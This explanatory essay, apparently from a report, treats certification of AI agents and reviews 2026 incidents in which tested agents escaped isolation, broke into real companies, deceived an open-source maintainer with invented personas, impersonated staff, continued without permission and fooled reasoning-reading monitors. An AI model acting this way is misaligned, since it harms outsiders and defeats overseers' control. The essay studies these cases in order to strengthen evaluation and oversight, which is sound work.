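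Replaying recorded use starts from real past jobs. For the maintenance agent, these could be last month's bug reports, with the repositories restored to their state at the time. The certifier should still read some of the runs that broke no rule, because a person may notice harm that the specification does not prohibit.

As with any recording of the registry, the laboratory has to invent an answer when the agent makes a query that wasn't recorded. OpenAI warns that models can detect inconsistencies in such simulated answers even when the conversation around them is real. A recording also lacks any changes made to the registry after it was taken.

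Inspecting the model's internals is the nearest equivalent to reading the engine software. It is much less precise, because a language model's weights do not contain explicit conditions that an analyst could find, as the Volkswagen code did. At worst, Heidari and colleagues' probes scored just over 0.7, which means that they could pick out the test prompt from a random pair of one test and one real prompt roughly 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That may be good enough to compare two large sets of scenarios for realism, but not to decide which individual runs to discard. The test prompts and real conversations also differed in subject and style, which may account for part of the probes' ability to tell them apart.

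Researchers can also suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested and see how its behaviour changes, as Anthropic did. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests. By adjusting its internal activity, they made it behave during a test as it did with real users. They could tell that the adjustment worked because they had planted the difference. With an ordinary agent, nobody knows the right answer beforehand. A strong adjustment can also damage the model, and one model in Heidari and colleagues' experiments returned empty answers at some settings. A certifier would also need access to the weights, which the maintenance agent's operator may not have.

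Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that its methods for measuring this are imperfect.

For the maintenance agent, the certifier could sensibly perturb every standard scenario first, then make realistic pairs for the rules that protect outsiders, and then replay a sample of recorded jobs before each new version goes into use. If the two halves of a pair give different results and nobody can explain why, it is worth asking to inspect the model. If the developer refuses access, the certifier should base the failure rate on the worse half of the pair.

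## What happened when tested agents reached real systems

During 2026, several organisations discovered that agents they were testing had acted against real companies and people. In each case, somebody had decided beforehand what the agent should be able to reach, so a certifier can compare what they would have certified based on that plan with what happened.

On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published one of the most detailed accounts, *Incident Report* (2026). It covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise using seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

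### An open connection at AISI

Each agent had to break into a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. According to OpenAI, AISI authorised attacks only on the simulated networks, and the prompt listed these networks and several systems that were off limits. The agents also had live internet access to download tools, but nobody told them what else they could or could not do with it. To measure the models' full abilities, AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity.

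In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get harmful code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press a real maintainer to accept the code. When someone objected publicly, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. A suspicious member of the public ran it in an isolated environment. According to the technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026), the agent briefly had access to that environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

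The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. The exercise itself was not monitored as it ran, but on 28 July AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

AISI ran the agents in virtual machines to keep them away from its other systems, and this worked, since no agent tried to break out or attack AISI. If a certifier had examined the plan beforehand, a certificate for the virtual machines would have been accurate, but it would have protected only AISI. The agent could still reach the maintainer through an open connection, and the maintainer's only protection was how the agent interpreted its instructions.

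### What 10 in 122 measures

Ten of the 122 runs were bad, a rate of 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 15%. If the true rate were 4%, ten or more bad runs would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and ten or fewer would be equally unlikely if it were just under 15%.

The overall figure combines very different models. Sol's two actions came from a single run, so the other nine bad runs must have been Mythos 5's:

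| Model | Runs | Bad runs | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 15% |
| The other five together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4% to 15% |

If AISI had run all seven models equally often and each model's rate had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been about 3.4%. The other five models had only clean runs, but each had only about nine, which is compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

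All the intervals in the table understate the uncertainty because they assume independent runs, and these runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left accounts and materials that later agents found and used. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained activity.

Even a precise figure would not measure how often deployed products fail, because AISI did not draw the runs from ordinary use. It asked the agents to attack something, removed filters that customers normally get, and gave some agents the wrong prompt, which made the task look impossible within its scope. The maintenance agent would have different tasks and safeguards, so its failure rate could be higher or lower than 8.2%.

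### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In AISI's case the connection was open by design, but OpenAI had meant to keep its agents in an isolated environment. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), they escaped by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, then reached Hugging Face's production systems.

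Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out.

In August 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the break-in seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the scorer worked, whereas Willison (2026) had described it in July as an attempt to get the solutions to the test.

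A certificate based on the intended isolation would have been wrong to rule out effects on outsiders and effects between agents. An inspector might well have approved the environment, because nobody knew about the vulnerability until the agents used it. The barrier's record with earlier agents would not have helped much either, because those agents may have been unable to find the vulnerability.

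The agents read each other's messages, so one agent's decision to attack could influence hundreds of others. The whole group may provide little more evidence than one independent run, so reporting 700 out of 1,200 as a 58% failure rate would be a mistake.

### Anthropic's misconfigured exercises

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July, the company announced that three of its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic (2026) reported a fourth incident, which had occurred in January.

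An outside firm, Irregular, had built all four exercises. The prompts told the agents that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did to outsiders | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into a third party's system, changed its settings and read one person's private information | It used up its text allowance |
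| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target; in the worst run, it downloaded user records and deleted an account | In the worst run, the company's system stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | Published a harmful package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Searched about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

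The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach before its July announcement had not noticed anything.

A certifier who believed the prompts would have concluded that the agent could not harm outsiders, whatever it did, because it had no connection to the outside world. The certifier would then have had no reason to test how the agent treats outsiders. Anthropic's other tests didn't fill this gap. The company says it saw no warning of misconduct this serious in those tests, and that it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

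In the January case, the agent accidentally made its own target unreachable, realised that the task had become impossible, and tried to abort, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. The agent tried to give up seven more times, but also kept looking for other routes and eventually broke into a stranger's system. Certifying that this agent tries to stop when a task is impossible would have been correct but would not have prevented the break-in.

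### Three incidents, six runs and 141,006 records

Anthropic's July figure was three incidents in six runs, out of 141,006 evaluations. Four of the runs hit the same organisation, so the company counted them as one incident, but the figure is sometimes given as six incidents. Counting organisations would also give three, while counting every system that installed the harmful package would give more than fifteen.

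AISI and Anthropic counted different things, so their rates don't show whose agents were more dangerous. AISI counted any unsanctioned action, including failed attempts, and found 10 in 122 runs. Anthropic counted only runs in which the agent gained access to a real organisation's systems, and found six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times higher, but by Anthropic's standard its ten runs would fall to one or none, depending on whether the suspicious user's isolated environment counts.

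The denominators differ too. All of AISI's runs had an open connection. Anthropic's 141,006 were runs in which it thought the agent *could* have obtained one, and an agent without a connection cannot attack a stranger, however it is inclined to behave. The number of bad runs that a search finds is approximately

$$N\times e\times p\times d$$

where $N$ is the number of runs searched, $e$ is the share in which the agent could reach outsiders, $p$ is the failure rate in those runs, and $d$ is the share of failures that the search detects. An incident count is the whole product. A certifier needs $p$.

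Assuming the search found every failure, six bad runs would mean a failure rate of 10% if only 60 of the 141,006 runs had an open connection, and 0.1% if 6,000 did. If the search missed half the failures, both rates would double.

According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic's search missed a separate batch of records, which the company found in August while preparing material for METR. That batch contained the fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs.

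Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Claude reviewed 9.2 million that a first scan had picked out, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, so the apparent rate had fallen nearly 3,000-fold since July, though the only new fact about the agents' conduct was one more break-in. The larger search is good evidence that Anthropic has found most of the serious cases in its records, but it is little evidence of what the next agent will do if somebody leaves a connection open.

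### Rates from simulations

In a simulation, the tester knows how many runs gave the agent an opportunity to misbehave, and so can calculate how often it did. On 28 September, AISI published a comparison of two OpenAI models in full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The targets were part of a software supply chain, the components that other people's programs rely on.

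The percentages mean little without the number of runs. They would fit 14 bad runs out of 48 for Astra and 3 out of 48 for Sol, although larger samples would fit too. With 48 runs each, the 95% intervals would be roughly 17% to 44% for Astra and 1% to 17% for Sol. Astra would still look worse, but the size of the difference would be quite uncertain.

OpenAI claims the opposite, that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol does. Its system card for Astra, a document describing the model's tests and risks, reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. The card also lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of OpenAI's alignment results.

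Both findings could be correct, because Astra might behave better in ordinary programming than when it is trying to win a security exercise. The programming tasks look more relevant to the maintenance agent. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra's simulated targets included open-source maintainers, the kind of people the maintenance agent works alongside. Astra also sometimes asked for permission and continued without receiving it. Socket, a security vendor, criticizes OpenAI for leaving these independent results out of its launch announcement, although the system card includes them.

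Anthropic's simulations show the same dependence on the scenario. In one, the only solution to a security exercise lay outside the permitted scope. In the second, agents had ordinary engineering jobs that they could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of their environment. The third was a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. The table gives the share of runs in which each model did serious harm, tried to cross the boundary, or attacked the simulated platform:

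| Model | Security exercise | Engineering jobs | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

A certifier who used only the Hugging Face scenario would have cleared every model in the table. The scenario can be failed, however, because a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its scoring carried out the attack in 38% of runs. In Anthropic's figures, Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary more often than Mythos 5, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst model in all its replications.

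The absolute rates are less reliable than the broad differences between models. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so a fixed set of scenarios would probably produce lower rates. Also, whenever a model did serious harm in the security exercise, it treated at least part of the situation as fake in its reasoning, which is correct in a simulation.

### Separating the set-up from the agent

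Several critics mostly blame how the organisations ran their tests. Willison calls AISI's result "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet and the missing classifiers. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points to a fault in the supply chain for evaluations, because one partner built all four of Anthropic's exercises. Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. That suspicion is hard to reconcile with the fact that Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, or that a government institute criticised its own precautions.

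In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier argues from AISI's published prompt that the models found loopholes and broke no rules. On that reading, AISI's specification failed because it didn't rule out inventing colleagues to deceive a stranger, which a human tester would know not to do. The models deceived the maintainer whether or not they broke any rules.

Anthropic revised its explanation of its incidents. In July, it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the agents had been told that nothing they encountered was real. By September, it had concluded that the models were also reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what it wrote. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists a related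 charge by the critic Nathan Calvin that Anthropic gave Congress the misconfiguration explanation and later retreated from it.

The best evidence for separating the two kinds of failure comes from reruns. Anthropic's researchers took the record of an incident, changed one thing shortly before a harmful action, and let the model continue from there many times. For Opus 4.7, they measured how often it went on to interact with the real company's system:

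| What the researchers added | Continued |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, so more proof of this made no difference. It had assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and it never checked. The set-up was partly at fault, because a clear statement of who had given permission might have prevented the attack. But a certifier should still count the attack as the agent's failure, because the agent knowingly attacked a real company based on a guess.

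Mythos 5 responded differently. When it was about to commit to publishing the package, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that it was real from about 11% to 88%. It still carried on in about 45% of reruns, the same as without the stronger evidence. It stopped publishing by the original route when given one unambiguous line stating that it had reached a live public system, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

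Reminders about scope quickly lost much of their effect. A message limiting Mythos 5 to the systems named in its task stopped it in 90% of reruns when the message was the last thing the model read, but in 40% when three of the model's own turns followed the message. Anthropic had suggested in July that a prompt with a clear scope would probably have kept its agents off the internet. That may still be true, because these reminders came after the agent had already gone out of scope. But AISI's prompt named the permitted networks, and agents still left them.

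The reruns also have limits. They start partway through a run, so the model may simply continue a pattern from the earlier steps. In the longer reruns, another model simulates the tools' outputs.

In the most reassuring of the four incidents, the internal research model stopped on its own once it recognised a real target. Anthropic found this cautiously encouraging in July, but when the researchers reran that moment, the model backed off only about one time in 18. A single good outcome in an incident is therefore also weak evidence.

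A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can repeat the agent's mistakes. When Anthropic later applied one of its monitors to the Mythos 5 record, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's talk of a simulation led the monitor to treat them as harmless. With the reasoning hidden, it flagged about half. But hiding the reasoning can also make a monitor miss harm. In the internal research model's case, the monitor flagged nothing unless it could see the reasoning in which the agent acknowledged the harm.

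METR is independently investigating Anthropic's incidents. Its November report on Anthropic was a separate study of how the company uses AI in its own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

### Does it take an instruction to attack?

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the agent to attack anything. AISI also sees no clear sign of it outside testing. This matters for the maintenance agent, whose operator would never give it a hacking exercise. The simulated engineering jobs are some evidence against Anthropic's view, because several models tried to cross the boundary even though the jobs had nothing to do with security.

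An incident in October supports the same conclusion. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), which relays a report by BleepingComputer, describes an experiment by the research company Trajectory Labs. To see what agents do when a task has no solution, the company asked them for the official answers to nonexistent problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark owned by the research organisation Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them never to stop.

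On 20 October, about 40 of the agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrators' credentials and private records, and some posed as its staff. Nobody had told them to break into anything or pretend to be anyone. Epoch AI noticed the activity and opened a channel for the agents to write to its employees. In three hours it recorded 487 messages, more than 200 attempts to reach the private records, and 36,411 requests to an address it had set up as a test. Trajectory Labs says the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

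The researchers then moved the experiment to a local copy of the website. Anyone certifying the agents on the basis of that change would have concluded that they could now interfere only with the copy. Some agents recognised the substitution and went back to the real site. When the researchers blocked direct access, the agents tried other ways to reach it.

Few agents are ordered never to stop, but it is not unusual for them to face impossible tasks. The Opus 4.6 agent had broken its own target, Opus 4.7 had spent most of its run failing to find what it was looking for, and some of AISI's agents had prompts that made their task look unsolvable. The maintenance agent might have to fix a security hole in a package whose owner has disappeared, with no permitted way to publish the repair. Its test scenarios should include jobs like this and a working stop command, and the certifier should score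 giving up as a pass.

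## Issuing, limiting and renewing the certificate

The operator of the maintenance agent has applied for a certificate that the agent does not interfere with others, and the certifier now has to decide on the application using the evidence. The agent's design labels its data and limits where that data can flow. The agent completed 1,000 runs without interfering with anyone, which puts its failure rate at no more than about 1.6% after allowing for repeated scenarios. But when the laboratory switched to realistic host names, the agent took out-of-scope actions in 9 of 200 runs.

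### The assurance case

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and railways organise decisions like this with an assurance case, a written argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. It links a claim to the evidence and explains why the one supports the other. It also lists the conditions under which the claim lapses. For the 1,000 clean runs, it might look like this:

| Part | Content |
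|---|---|
| Claim | The agent interferes with others in at most 1.6% of its jobs |
| Evidence | Logs of 100 scenarios, run ten times each, with no interference |
| Argument | The scenarios resemble the operator's jobs, and runs of the same scenario have a correlation of about 0.5 |
| Lapses if | The model, prompt, tools, permissions or neighbouring agents change, or the scenarios turn out not to resemble the jobs |

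Writing the argument down separately from the evidence helps because the argument can fail even when the evidence is sound. The nine failures show that the agent behaves differently when host names look real, as the operator's do. The clean runs therefore no longer support a claim about the operator's jobs, although the failures give no reason to doubt the logs of those runs.

Someone who did not write the case should look for other reasons it might be wrong. For instance, the correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. If it were 0.9, the 1,000 runs would be equivalent to only about 110 independent runs, and the bound would be 2.7%.

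### Refusing the broad claim

The operator's agent handles 500 jobs a day, or 10,000 in a month of 20 working days. Even without the nine failures, a bound of 1.6% would allow about 160 cases of interference a month. The true number could be zero, but the tests can't rule out 160, and few of the strangers affected would accept that many as non-interference.

The realistic runs make the claim untenable. At a failure rate of 4.5%, the agent would take 450 out-of-scope actions a month, with a 95% interval of roughly 200 to 800 if the runs were independent.

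Pooling all the runs would give 9 failures in 1,200, or 0.75%, but another 10,000 artificial runs would bring that rate below 0.1% without changing the agent.

The labels do little to support the operator's case either, since they were in place during the nine bad runs. Suppose the logs show that in each of these runs the agent withdrew an old version of one of the operator's packages. Nobody had asked it to, and strangers still used that version. The operator had set conditions for committing and publishing but had forgotten the registry client's withdraw command.

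### A certificate for 200 jobs a month

The operator can remove the withdraw command and make the guard on every route to the registry reject withdrawal requests. This prevents further withdrawals, but it doesn't explain why realistic names changed the agent's behaviour. The agent might do something else on the next such job, so the certifier also wants a person to approve every release.

Nobody could do that properly for 500 releases a day. At one minute each, they would take more than eight hours. The certifier therefore limits the agent to 200 jobs a month, or ten per working day, and goes through the claims one at a time:

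| Claim | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not interfere with others | Nine bad runs in 200 | Refuse |
| It interferes in at most 1.6% of jobs | Clean runs with artificial names only | Refuse |
| It uploads only to the operator's packages | A verified guard on every route | Grant |
| It sends at most 45 requests a minute, including failed ones | A verified counter on the same routes | Grant |
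| It cannot withdraw a published version | The changed client and guard | Grant after inspection |
| It publishes nothing until a person approves that exact release | An approval check in the harness | Grant, for up to 200 jobs a month |
| It harms a stranger in fewer than 0.5% of jobs | None yet | Wait for new tests |

The certificate would state only the claims that were granted. A stranger who reads it would learn that the agent can't overwrite other people's packages or flood the registry, and that a person has looked at each release. It would not guarantee that the reviewer notices a faulty release. If the agent did 200 jobs a month and proposed a harmful release in 4.5% of them, the reviewer would see nine harmful releases a month, and a reviewer who caught eight would still let one through.

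The cap on jobs also reduces the evidence needed for the last claim. If the certifier is willing to tolerate one harmful job a month on average, the number of independent clean runs needed at 95% confidence depends on how much the agent is used:

| Jobs a month | Failure rate that gives one a month | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 598 |

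A laboratory could plausibly write 598 different scenarios. The scenarios would have to use realistic names and be new to the developer, who has by now studied the nine failures. If the agent recognised half of the scenarios as tests, the certifier would need about twice as many.

### Releasing it in stages

On 1 May 2026, CISA, the NSA and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published security guidance for organisations adopting AI agents. According to ExecutiveGov, the agencies advise deploying agents incrementally and reassessing them continuously. TinyFish, a vendor's newsletter, quotes their advice to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until evaluation methods mature, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

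For the maintenance agent, the operator could begin with 100 jobs and offer the resulting releases only to users who volunteer to try them. If the agent still failed 4.5% of the time, there would be a 99% chance of at least one failure in those 100 jobs, and four or five on average. At full volume, the same problem could cause hundreds of failures before it was found. The first stage is much less likely to reveal rarer failures. If the agent failed 0.5% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 100 jobs would be only about 39%.

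Real jobs are valuable evidence because the agent has less reason to suspect a test. The certifier can also decide beforehand how many failures on them to accept as bad luck. At 200 jobs a month and a failure rate of 0.5%, four or more failures in one month would occur only about 2% of the time, so the certifier could write into the certificate that four failures in a month suspend it. The claims about guards need a stricter rule. A single upload to somebody else's package would disprove the claim that the agent can't make one, so the certificate should end at once.

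### Records outside the operator's control

All of this depends on someone noticing the failures. NIST (2026) drew on three workshops and a literature review to list the gaps in monitoring deployed AI systems, and found repeated calls for more guidance on field studies and incident monitoring.

In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published more specific practices, although mainly for training and evaluation. According to the National Law Review's summary, operators should define each agent's intended boundary and monitor the model, the harness, the host machine and the network. The agent must not be able to reach the monitors or their logs. Operators should also place canaries, which are decoys that reveal when an agent is outside its boundary, and treat the agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor that reads it.

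For the maintenance agent, a canary could be a fake contractor's upload key. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so a single attempt is informative.

The security vendor's co-founder, writing in TechRadar, points out that these layers leave out the credentials a deployed agent uses to act. The system that receives a request keeps its own log of who made it, and the agent can't write to that log. He would treat the agent's account of itself as a claim to check. Here, the registry's log would show every upload and withdrawal even if the operator's records were missing or wrong. A certificate that protects outsiders should therefore require the registry to keep such a log and give the certifier access to it.

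The registry also has to keep its log long enough to investigate breaches that are reported late. A year seems a sensible minimum, at least for uploads, withdrawals and refused requests. The same article says that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm another. Companies typically keep logs for 90 days, so Australia would have had six days left to save its evidence, and the companies in Google's case would have had no time left.

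MeriTalk reports that participants in a NIST workshop saw a conflict between preserving prompts and tool records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. The maintenance agent's records would include confidential security reports, so the operator might keep those encrypted and give the certifier access only after an incident.

The operator should report near misses too. The agencies ask organisations to share them voluntarily with NIST and the NSA, focusing on what the agent did without permission and why. If blocked attempts to use other people's keys rose from 2 a month to 20, the certifier would want to know before a guard failed. But an operator will report fewer near misses if each report endangers its certificate. The certifier could avoid this by requiring reports and penalising the operator only for near misses it fails to report. It could find some of these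 by comparing the operator's reports with the registry's log of refused requests.

### Stopping and restarting

If the fake key triggered an alarm, an operator following the October practices would automatically shut down the affected run, pause similar agents, revoke the credentials the agent had obtained, and save the evidence, including tool calls that the harness rejected. Investigators would have people verify the main facts and would cross-check them with models from a different family, which are less likely to share the agent's blind spots. Investigators would also look for anything the agent left behind, such as a backdoor in the code.

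Saving evidence matters more for agents than for ordinary software because an investigator may be unable to reproduce a failure. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists this among the workshop's findings, along with the problem that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to several connected services.

Before restarting, the operator rebuilds the agent from verified copies and checks that the monitors, logs, network limits and stop command all work. It should also confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the recorded actions. A replay is a good test of the controls on one known sequence, but it gives little evidence about the agent, which may act differently next time, so the certifier would still need to run the agent again in similar scenarios. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies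 want senior leadership to be satisfied with the risk before work resumes, and they recommend independent auditors for the controls.

The practices' advice to notify compromised third parties also covers those whose systems the agent used only to reach its target. The agencies also recommend sharing timelines and transcripts with the affected parties' incident responders. For a broken package, the registry could forward a notice to every account that had downloaded it.

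If the developer retrains the model, this may reinforce the bad behaviour or make it harder to detect later, and the agencies warn against recovery methods that do either. A certifier should be cautious about a model that stopped triggering the alarm after its developer trained it on that alarm.

### Changes that require a new assessment

The certificate covers the agent as tested, so each kind of change invalidates some of the evidence:

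| Change | Evidence that lapses | Needed before the agent resumes |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | All behavioural evidence | The full tests, including realistic pairs |
| New prompt | Behavioural evidence for every rule the prompt could affect | The tests for those rules, plus a sample of the rest |
| New or updated tool | Design evidence for that tool, and tests that used it | Inspection of each command, then new runs |
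| Wider permission | Any claim that relied on the old limit | Inspection of the guards, and scenarios that tempt the agent to misuse the permission |
| New neighbouring agents | Compatibility results and the estimate of total load | Runs beside the newcomers, and a new total |

Claims about the guards can remain valid under a new model, because ordinary code enforces them. Developers replace models often, so the operator has a practical reason to put as much as possible into the guards.

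Changes to the prompt are the hardest to judge. Correcting a spelling mistake probably doesn't affect the agent's behaviour, but nobody can prove that by reading the prompt. The certifier could allow small edits if the agent passes a fixed set of perhaps 100 scenarios, and run the same set weekly to detect whether the model's developer has replaced it without changing its name. A set of that size would reveal a large deterioration but could easily miss a small one.

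Neighbours can change without the operator's knowledge, so the registry has to announce new agents. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists multi-agent stability among ten principles for managing agents, but says practices for systems of several agents are less mature than some of the others.

When an agent keeps a memory, no single update marks the point where it becomes a different agent. The EU's AI Act raises a related problem because it requires a provider to reassess a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) examines where expected adaptation ends and such a modification begins. It concludes that high-risk agents whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. For the maintenance agent, the simplest answer is to restore its memory to the certified snapshot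 every month.

The certificate should expire, perhaps after a year, even without any known change. Bug reports, attackers and the registry's users will have changed by then, and the certifier can draw new scenarios from the year's jobs.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, stress that it gives no technical specification for an individual system. A company could have a good procedure for reviewing incidents, assign someone to each risk, and still run an agent that withdraws packages when the host names look real. The registry's users would learn very little from the company's certificate, even though it would be accurate.

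National accreditation bodies check the firms that issue the certificates. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for those firms (ISO, 2025).

### AIUC-1 and the money behind it

AIUC-1 comes closer to certifying an agent. The startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser describes it as having more than 50 controls in six areas, with an annual audit and quarterly technical tests. The controls cover risks such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions.

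AIUC and audit firms share the work of certification. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC first helps the vendor close any gaps, then runs the technical tests, and the audit comes last. Schellman (2026), an audit firm, says in its announcement that it collects the audit evidence, while AIUC does the testing and issues the certificate. AIUC accredited Sensiba (2026), another auditor, after watching it audit a customer-service company.

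AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) reports more than 5,000 adversarial simulations for one maker of voice agents. If 5,000 independent simulations had all been passed, they would put the failure rate below 0.06% for attacks of those kinds. A buyer should ask how many failed and how many were rewordings of each other. A buyer should also ask which agent the vendor submitted, because Zeltser points out that the scheme doesn't define "AI agent" and lets the vendor choose the scope.

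In August, ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, found that Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, had added AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 to its list of certificates. If the maintenance agent ran on a product like Cursor's, the operator could rely on some of the vendor's tests, but those tests wouldn't have covered the operator's keys, prompt or forgotten withdraw command. At 10,000 jobs a month, the agent would also complete 30,000 jobs between quarterly tests.

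The main criticism concerns AIUC's incentives, since it wrote the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser cites the critic Zack Korman, who sees conflicts of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement with credit ratings before 2008, when the companies being rated paid the agencies. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to certify carefully, because AIUC itself would bear losses on certified agents.

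In *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, compares the company's role to that of car insurers, who developed crash tests and charge less for cars with airbags. An agent that does better in the audit could get cheaper cover, which would give its maker a reason to improve it.

The founders' reply holds only to the extent that AIUC bears the losses. The ElevenLabs announcement says "leading insurers" offer the policy. If those insurers pay most claims and AIUC earns money on each certificate or policy, a bad certificate would hurt AIUC mainly through its reputation. AIUC could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how much of each loss it bears.

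An insurer has limited reason to protect an agent's neighbours, because it loses money only on harm that somebody claims for. A stranger whose product fails for an afternoon because of a faulty package is unlikely to sue, so hundreds of such failures might cost the insurer nothing. An insurer can also profit from a dangerous agent if the premium is high enough. Insurers are rewarded for pricing claims accurately, which gives them the most reason to discourage interference when the harm is large and easy to trace.

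Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports a partnership between AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' institute that governs SOC 2, a widely used report on software vendors' controls. The institute's independence rules could help, provided they apply to the technical tests as well as the audit.

### European conformity assessment

The EU AI Act sets legal requirements for high-risk systems and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. Autischer and colleagues explain that a provider that follows such a standard is presumed to conform, but only after the EU has listed the standard in its Official Journal. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider may assess its own conformity.

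The standards are late. Nannini and colleagues report that in early 2026, only one of the seven main drafts, on quality management, had completed its public enquiry. The standards bodies were aiming to finish in the last quarter of the year. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July also postponed the duties, to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates.

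The maintenance agent would probably need no such assessment. Nannini and colleagues list transparency duties under the AI Act for coding agents, as well as the Cyber Resilience Act if the code ends up in digital products. An agent that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk, even if it has far less power to disrupt other people's systems.

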